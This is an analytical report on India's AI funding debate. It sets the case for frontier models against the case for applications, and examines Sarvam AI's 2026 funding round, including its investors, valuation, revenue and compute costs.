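Debjani Ghosh thinks the choice between research and diffusion is "the wrong debate". She is a distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog, the body reviewing the government's strategy, and used to run Intel's business in South Asia. In a podcast interview, *India's AI Ambitions and the Road to Viksit Bharat* (Singh and Ghosh, 2026), she argued that without frontier research India would only be spreading "imported intelligence", some of it made from India's own data.

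She then asked what would happen if the supply stopped once hospitals, schools and ministries had built AI into their daily work. This is a good point. If Nilekani's plan succeeds and Indians use AI more widely, a cut-off would do more harm, which is a reason to take Raghavan's plan seriously.

But the point doesn't settle how to divide a budget, since spending 90 per cent on models and 10 per cent on applications would count as doing both, and so would the reverse. With ₹1,000 crore for the Mission this year, a large training run leaves noticeably less for speech data or farm services. Ghosh also didn't consider open-weight models, which could keep many of those hospitals and schools running at a lower cost. She says Aadhaar and UPI started with a problem and not a technology, which sounds more like an argument for Nilekani's order of priorities.

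### Support with a fixed end date

Kiran Gajendra, the network architect who objected to India's reliance on imported chips, argues in ThePrint that no investor will fund an Indian frontier model while American companies offer free chatbots and Chinese ones publish their models. He says the government could change that by promising to buy Indian AI for its offices and public services. He notes that China's AI companies grew up in a largely protected home market.

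India's experience with protection makes him cautious. For decades after independence, the country shielded its industries from foreign competition, and they stopped improving. He thinks this helped cause the economic crisis of 1991. He therefore wants the government to set a firm end date for its help and to offer it only where India can compete.

It is hard to convince companies that government support will end on the date set. Suppose a ministry runs a farmers' helpline on an Indian model, and its support for the developer is due to end in 2030. If the company can't survive without the contract, the minister has to extend it or risk losing the helpline, and the company knows this. The company would be more likely to believe the deadline if the ministry had already tested a replacement.

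A single end date for support also suits a car factory better than a language model developer. A developer could be competitive when its support ends but well behind two years later because it can't pay for the next training run. Regular tests like South Korea's would show the problem sooner.

### Who wants public money spent on what?

The table compares the Mission's budget with what each person or organisation has proposed. A dash means they haven't clearly asked for public money there. Vembu isn't included because he discussed which models India should use, not what the government should fund.

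| | Chips and data centres | Models | Data | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | 44%, for access to GPUs | 19% | 2% | 7% |
| Nilekani | Yes | Small ones | Yes | Yes |
| Raghavan | Yes | Yes, from a few companies | – | Buy Indian AI |
| Pai | Yes, on a very large scale | Through the fund | – | – |
| Takshashila | – | Open ones | Yes | Yes |
| Sahdev | Keep existing subsidies | – | First call on new money | – |
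| Ghosh | Yes | Yes, including frontier research | – | Yes |
| Gajendra | Packaging, assembly and specialised chips | Buy Indian ones until a fixed date | – | Buy Indian ones until a fixed date |

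## What did investors pay for in Sarvam's 2026 round, and which side does it support?

Private investors put about $309 million into Sarvam between June and August 2026, roughly 12 times the computing support the government had planned for it. They valued the company at $1.5 billion, or about 300 times its annual revenue. HCLTech supplied nearly half the money and expects to earn its return mainly from small, specialised models and the services around them. Nilekani could therefore cite the round in support of his view almost as easily as Raghavan could.

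### Who bought shares, and at what price?

Sarvam raised $234 million at the first close, on 15 June, from HCLTech, the American firm Bessemer Venture Partners, and two existing shareholders, Khosla Ventures and Peak XV. HCLTech's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosures Requirements)* (2026) puts its own purchase at ₹1,427.25 crore in cash for 41,421 shares, or 10.46 per cent of Sarvam. Business Recorder's *India's HCLTech to buy 10.5% stake in Sarvam AI* (2026) converts the price to $150.7 million, which leaves about $83 million from the other three investors. Lightspeed, an early backer, did not take part, according to Business Today.

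Sarvam raised about $75 million more in an extension of the round, which became public in early August. Citing a filing with the company registry, Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor* that Sarvam issued 20,251 new shares for about ₹698 crore. Nvidia was the largest buyer, followed by the investment firm Glade Brook Capital. A group that included Gaja Capital, Indigo Ventures and several family offices supplied the remaining ₹270 crore or so.

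| Investor | Amount | Stake after August | Other dealings with Sarvam |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | ₹1,427 crore | 9.95% | Builds applications on Sarvam's platforms |
| Nvidia | ₹238 crore | 1.66% | Makes the chips Sarvam uses |
| Glade Brook | ₹190 crore | 1.33% | – |
| Bessemer, Khosla and Peak XV | About ₹790 crore together | – | Khosla and Peak XV already held shares |
| Indian government | No cash | 1–2%, reportedly | Subsidises Sarvam's computing and buys its services |

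The two founders hold just over 38 per cent of Sarvam, almost four times HCLTech's stake. That is less than half, though Kanchwala calls it a majority.

HCLTech paid about ₹344,570 a share in June, and the August investors paid the same price. HCLTech's purchase implies a valuation of about $1.44 billion after the first close. Sarvam announced a post-money valuation (one that includes the new investment) of $1.5 billion, which probably included the $66 million it had yet to raise. The August extension brought the valuation to ₹14,342 crore, or about $1.51 billion.

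Tracxn, a company that tracks start-up funding, gives a higher total of $345 million for the round, with $255 million in June and $90 million in August, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026). Tracxn may have included investments that Sarvam left out of its announcements, such as the government's. A different exchange rate can't explain the extra $36 million, because Tracxn's figure is 9 per cent higher for June and 20 per cent higher for August. The similar figure of $349 million in some newspapers is Sarvam's total since 2023, including about $40 million from earlier rounds.

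### How the government gets a stake

The government was preparing to take 1–2 per cent of Sarvam without paying cash, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, which cites The Economic Times. Sarvam had given the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are loans that must convert into shares, in return for subsidised GPUs. An official said the government had to get something of value for its support under the IndiaAI Mission.

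At the August valuation, a stake of 1–2 per cent would be worth ₹143–287 crore. The ₹98.68 crore subsidy reported by the press would have bought only 0.7 per cent at the price HCLTech paid. The government may be getting its shares at a discount, as holders of convertible debt often do. It may also be counting more of Sarvam's ₹247 crore computing bill as its own contribution; the full bill would equal a stake of 1.7 per cent.

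Taxpayers would gain if Sarvam's value rose, which is more than they get from an ordinary subsidy. But such a small stake would give ministers almost no say in how the company is run, or in whether its other shareholders sell to a foreign buyer.

### A price of 300 times revenue

HCLTech's filing lists Sarvam's revenue as nothing in the year to March 2024, ₹1.5 crore the next year and ₹45.1 crore the year after. (The last figure is unaudited.) The ratio of price to revenue follows easily:

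1. At ₹94.7 to the dollar, ₹45.1 crore is about $4.8 million.
2. $1.5 billion divided by $4.8 million is a little over 300.

Investors valued Sarvam at 300 times its revenue, which had just risen 30-fold, because they expected more growth. If they eventually settled for a price of ten times revenue, Sarvam would need revenue of about $150 million (₹1,420 crore) a year to justify what they paid. Hemant Mohapatra estimates that all Indian companies together spend at most a few hundred million dollars a year on AI. Sarvam would have to win much of that market, wait for it to grow, or find revenue elsewhere, from governments and foreign clients.

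Low prices make the target harder to reach. Sarvam launched its voice agents at prices starting at one rupee a minute. At that price, earning ₹1,420 crore a year would require about 39 million one-minute calls a day. In June the company reported two million interactions a day. The cheap public services that Nilekani wants could therefore reach a huge number of farmers without bringing in enough revenue to satisfy Sarvam's shareholders.

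Peak XV's partners described a more hopeful calculation when they first invested. The founders often asked how they could deliver $10 worth of AI value to each of 500 million Indians by 2030, according to *Sarvam's Mission to Build a UPI for AI* (Sethi and Trivedi, 2023). That would total $5 billion, and Sarvam would need to collect only 3 per cent of it to earn $150 million. But many of those people would pay nothing, so a company or a ministry would have to pay for them.

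### What Sarvam sells, and to whom

Sarvam told ThePrint for *Built in India, served in India* (2026) that more than 90 per cent of its product use comes from businesses and governments that generate revenue. Its main products are Samvaad, which runs voice agents in 11 languages, and Akshar, which turns paper documents into digital records. It also sells Studio, a tool for dubbing and translation. Sarvam plans to add products for coding and agents.

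Insurance seems to be its busiest market. HCLTech's filing lists the insurers SBI Life and LIC as customers, along with the financial companies IDFC, Tata Capital and CRED. Dhruvaraj reports that SBI Life is introducing Samvaad for 80 million customers and 350,000 distributors. Sarvam AI also describes a telephone campaign for an unnamed leading insurer that supported renewals for 45 million policyholders. For example, a voice agent might call a policyholder in Madurai, remind her in Tamil that a premium is due and answer her questions about how to pay.

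Public bodies are the other important group. Sarvam provides voice services for Aadhaar in ten languages, and it works with the governments of Odisha and Tamil Nadu on computing infrastructure. Customers are using its document system to digitise more than 35 million pages, from insurance forms to old land records.

HCLTech's filing gives only Sarvam's total revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much comes from the state or from each product. Raghavan's argument is stronger if most of the revenue comes from banks and insurers that compared Sarvam with foreign suppliers, because that would be good evidence that Indian models can compete. Contracts from ministries that want to support an Indian company would be weaker evidence.

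The usage figures also need some care. Sarvam reported in June that interactions on its voice platform had doubled in two months and that requests from developers' software had tripled in three months, to 10 million a day. BasisPoint Insight points out that such growth doesn't show whether customers will come back. In a post about the investment, Vishal Gupta, Pankaj Mitra and Vatsalya Tandon of Bessemer credit Sarvam's applications with "billions of enterprise interactions". At two million conversations a day, it would take about 500 days to reach even one billion, so they were probably counting something broader.

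### How much computing will the money buy?

Sarvam told ThePrint that it would spend 30 to 50 per cent of the planned $300 million, or $90–150 million, on computing. How much computing this buys depends mostly on the rental price.

Sarvam's earlier allocation under the IndiaAI Mission works out to about ₹138 an hour for an Nvidia H100. NeuronFeed gives a range of ₹65–92 under the Mission, which it describes as about a third of what Amazon's cloud service charges. The Mission's lowest on-demand price for an H100 is ₹153, which a 40 per cent subsidy reduces to about ₹92, the top of that range. The table uses ₹92 as the subsidised price and three times that as a rough commercial price. A GPU-year is one GPU running for a year, or 8,760 hours.

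| Price of an H100 per hour | Cost of a GPU-year | GPU-years for $90 million | GPU-years for $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ₹92, with subsidy | ₹8.1 lakh | 10,600 | 17,600 |
| ₹138, full price under the Mission | ₹12.1 lakh | 7,100 | 11,800 |
| ₹276, rough commercial price | ₹24.2 lakh | 3,500 | 5,900 |

Dhruvaraj reports that Sarvam has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. At the middle price, the money would rent 10,000 H100s for eight to fourteen months. Blackwell chips are faster but cost more to rent, so the money would run out sooner with 10,000 of them.

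The round is too small to buy chips at this scale. In February, Odisha and Sarvam agreed on a $2.3 billion computing hub with about 25,000 GPUs, according to India TV (2026). That comes to $92,000 per GPU, presumably including the buildings and power supply. At that price, 10,000 GPUs would cost $920 million, three times the whole round.

American companies spend far more. Alphabet made $91 billion in capital investments in 2025, equal to Sarvam's planned $300 million about every 29 hours.

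Much of the computing money will also go to Nvidia, directly or through the cloud companies that buy its chips. Nvidia invested about $25 million. If it received only 30 per cent of Sarvam's lower estimate for computing, it would get $27 million in sales, so it can benefit from the investment whether or not Sarvam's models ever catch up. Kanchwala therefore treats the investment as a commercial bet on demand for Nvidia's chips in India.

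### Why HCLTech invested

Sarvam will build the platforms, and HCLTech will build industry applications on them to sell to its clients worldwide, as Agarwal (2026) explains in *Here's why HCLTech is betting $150 million on Sarvam*. For example, a German carmaker might want a model that answers its engineers' questions about decades of technical manuals. Sarvam could supply a base model and training tools. HCLTech's staff would clean up the manuals, train a small model on them and install it on the carmaker's own computers.

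HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, gave analysts a fuller explanation on 13 July. The transcript, *HCL Technologies Limited Q1 FY'27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), quotes him as saying that "the real value for enterprise often lies in smaller specialized models". He described a system in which small models trained on a company's own data handle most of its internal work. Harder requests go to a frontier model through a gateway that removes sensitive details, keeps records and controls the cost.

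Vijayakumar expected preparing data for these small models to bring in a new wave of engineering work. This is a services company's reason for investing in a model developer, and it is close to what Nilekani has recommended since 2024. He also told the analysts that HCLTech could use other models ("the model dependency itself need not be Sarvam"), but he thought the partnership would help the company carry out its plan.

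HCLTech also works with other AI developers. In the same call, Vijayakumar announced a business unit for Google's Gemini and access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. HCLTech (2026) later listed a partnership with Anthropic that includes putting Claude into some of HCLTech's software.

HCLTech could afford its investment in Sarvam, which was less than 8 per cent of its free cash flow over the previous year and less than its revenue from advanced AI services in a single quarter, $171 million. HCLTech's workforce shrank by 3,292 people in that quarter, and Vijayakumar said AI was eroding its more routine services. BasisPoint Insight describes the stake as a way for HCLTech to profit if value moves from labour to models and data. Such a hedge can make sense even for a company that doesn't believe Indian models will win.

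HCLTech plans to invest up to ₹3,500 crore of its own money in data centres, nearly two and a half times what it paid for its Sarvam shares. On 24 July it announced a data centre in Bhubaneswar with Sarvam and the Odisha government. The planned cost is ₹14,257 crore, almost exactly what investors think the whole of Sarvam is worth. State aid will cover part of that cost, and Vijayakumar expects chip suppliers, other partners and lenders to help fund HCLTech's data-centre plans.

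Analysts questioned this plan. One pointed out that IT services companies had done well in the cloud era without building their own clouds. Another asked what would happen if computing was no longer scarce by the time the data centre opened, since companies such as Meta had begun leasing out their capacity. Vijayakumar answered that clients with sensitive data wanted private systems and that the market was still badly short of GPUs. If he's right, Raghavan will get more of the Indian computing capacity he has asked for. Nilekani has also recommended spending on computing, so the largest sum connected with Sarvam's round is going to an area on which the two men agree.

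### Did investors back Indian models or Indian applications?

Agarwal calls HCLTech's investment "a significant endorsement" of India's ambitions for sovereign AI. Bessemer's reasons fit that description best. Its partners begin by asking "whose AI will power national infrastructure" and argue that defence, intelligence and regulated industries need AI built, trained and deployed in India. The stated uses of the money also support the case for India building its own models. Sarvam is spending it on its next frontier model, computing and an office in San Francisco to recruit researchers.

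Investors seem to have backed one team they thought could succeed, though. If they had wanted Indian models in general, they would probably have funded more of the companies that build them. Tracxn's report covers 34 companies working on AI for Indian languages, and those other than Sarvam raised $54 million in total in 2026. One of them, Gnani AI, which the government also chose to build a foundation model, raised $4.2 million in July. Raghavan would see nothing wrong with investors backing one team, since he wants India to concentrate on a few champions, but a minister can learn little from it about the prospects of the other model builders on the government's list.

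There is also good evidence that investors were paying for applications. Nearly all of Sarvam's use comes from organisations with specific tasks, such as renewing policies or reading land records. Sethi and Trivedi wrote in 2023 that the founders cared about making expensive services cheap for a whole population while other teams raced to build bigger models. Even Raghavan, in the statement announcing the round, said "our ambition is to diffuse this technology widely in India", which matches Nilekani's position.

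But if HCLTech had wanted only applications, it could have built them on DeepSeek or Llama for free. Buying a tenth of Sarvam gave it close access to people who know how to train models, and Vijayakumar mentioned Sarvam's research and training abilities as reasons for the partnership. He also told analysts that the biggest opportunity was "not to rent AI but to own the full stack". HCLTech's plan fits fairly well with Nilekani's claim that value moves to applications, but less well with his assumption that a company can safely leave the models to others.

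Companies that sell Indian-language ability compete directly with Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini already supports nine Indian languages and is training on more than 100, while OpenAI has worked with 261 experts to build a test of Indian-language skills. Tracxn's report suggests that companies that know a client well and fit AI into its daily work may be less exposed. Sarvam does both kinds of business, and the second may be more secure. If its models lose their lead in Tamil, an insurer may still keep Samvaad because it already works with the insurer's records and payment system.

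### Was the round too small to test Raghavan's plan?

BasisPoint Insight calls the first close "a drop in the ocean" by the standards of frontier AI, but Sarvam says good models cost less than people think. Pratyush Kumar said in February that the company had built advanced models with far fewer resources than others had assumed (Padmanabhan, 2026, *Sarvam AI can train competitive models*).

Both sides are right, but about different goals. Training Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model for 41 days to three months on 4,096 H100s would take roughly 460 to 920 GPU-years and cost $6–12 million at ₹138 per GPU-hour. Sarvam's computing budget could cover that run several times over, even after experiments, failed attempts and the cost of serving customers.

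A training run on the scale of xAI's Grok 4 would cost more than the whole round. Epoch AI's estimate for that model works out at about 40,000 GPU-years, or around $500 million at the same hourly price.

The funding can test whether Sarvam's engineers can train a much larger model and make it useful. Sarvam still has less money than the leading American companies, so falling short of their best models wouldn't prove that India lacks the ability to match them. Falling well behind Chinese models of similar size would be harder to excuse, because Sarvam would have had enough computing power for the final training run. Sarvam told ThePrint that it will need to raise more money later, and by then its investors will have seen the result.

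### Did the American order raise the price of independence?

The press had been reporting the round's main terms for nearly three months when Sarvam announced the first close, three days after the American order. The timing led people to connect the round with the order. Tracxn's report does so explicitly, noting that Sarvam "raised twice in the eight weeks that followed", and ThePrint describes the order as a catalyst for the company's business.

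In March, Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI To Raise $250Mn from Nvidia, Accel & HCLTech* (2026) cited a report that Sarvam was in advanced talks at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. In April, Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI Nears Mega Fundraise to Take on Global AI Giants* reported a larger sum, citing Bloomberg. On 14 May, Outlook Business reported that HCLTech would invest $150 million and Bessemer another $50 million.

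| 2026 | What the press or Sarvam reported | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Talks with Nvidia, Accel and HCLTech | $200–250 million | About $1.5 billion |
| April | Bessemer expected to lead, with Nvidia and Amazon | $300–350 million | $1.5–1.55 billion |
| 14 May | HCLTech expected to lead | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| 15 June | First close, three days after the order | $234 million | $1.5 billion |
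| August | Extension led by Nvidia | About $75 million | $1.51 billion |

The order therefore can't explain the valuation or HCLTech's decision to invest, and it doesn't explain Nvidia's or Glade Brook's. Outlook Business' *India's Sarvam AI Eyes $350 Mn Round Backed by Nvidia, Amazon* reported that Glade Brook was in talks before the first close to invest $20–25 million, and it put in about $20 million in August. The remaining August investors supplied about $28 million. Even if the order persuaded all of them, it would explain about 9 per cent of the money raised.

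Accel had decided by 1 April not to invest. The April report expected Amazon to take part, but neither Sarvam nor Kanchwala names it among the investors.

The order could have made Sarvam more valuable even though the share price didn't change in August, because companies often sell an extension at the price already agreed for the main round. It may also have affected customers more than investors. A bank that used to see an Indian model as a patriotic gesture might now see it as a sensible backup, and that would appear in Sarvam's revenue for the year to March 2027.

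### What a funding round can show about national policy

A valuation measures what a few investors expect to earn, but a government has to consider people who will never be Sarvam's customers. HCLTech could make a good profit selling small models to German carmakers without making any difference to Indian farmers.

The $1.5 billion valuation is less solid than it sounds, because it applies the price investors paid for about a fifth of the company to every share. Most of the shares Sarvam issued in August were preference shares, whose owners usually get their money back before other shareholders if a company is sold cheaply. Ordinary shares lack that protection and are normally worth somewhat less.

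The round is useful evidence on whether an Indian model developer can raise private money. Before 2026, Sarvam had raised about $40 million. The government then helped pay for the GPUs Sarvam used to train its two large models, and Outlook Business reports that investors became more interested after the company presented the models in February. This suggests that the subsidy worked as its supporters hoped, by helping a young company show what it could do, although no one can know whether investors would have come without it.

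That success weakens the case for giving Sarvam the same help again. A company that has just raised more than ₹2,900 crore can pay for its next training run, and the government could spend its money on work that private investors won't fund. The ₹99 crore the government reportedly contributed to Sarvam's last GPU allocation would increase the Mission's dataset budget by half.
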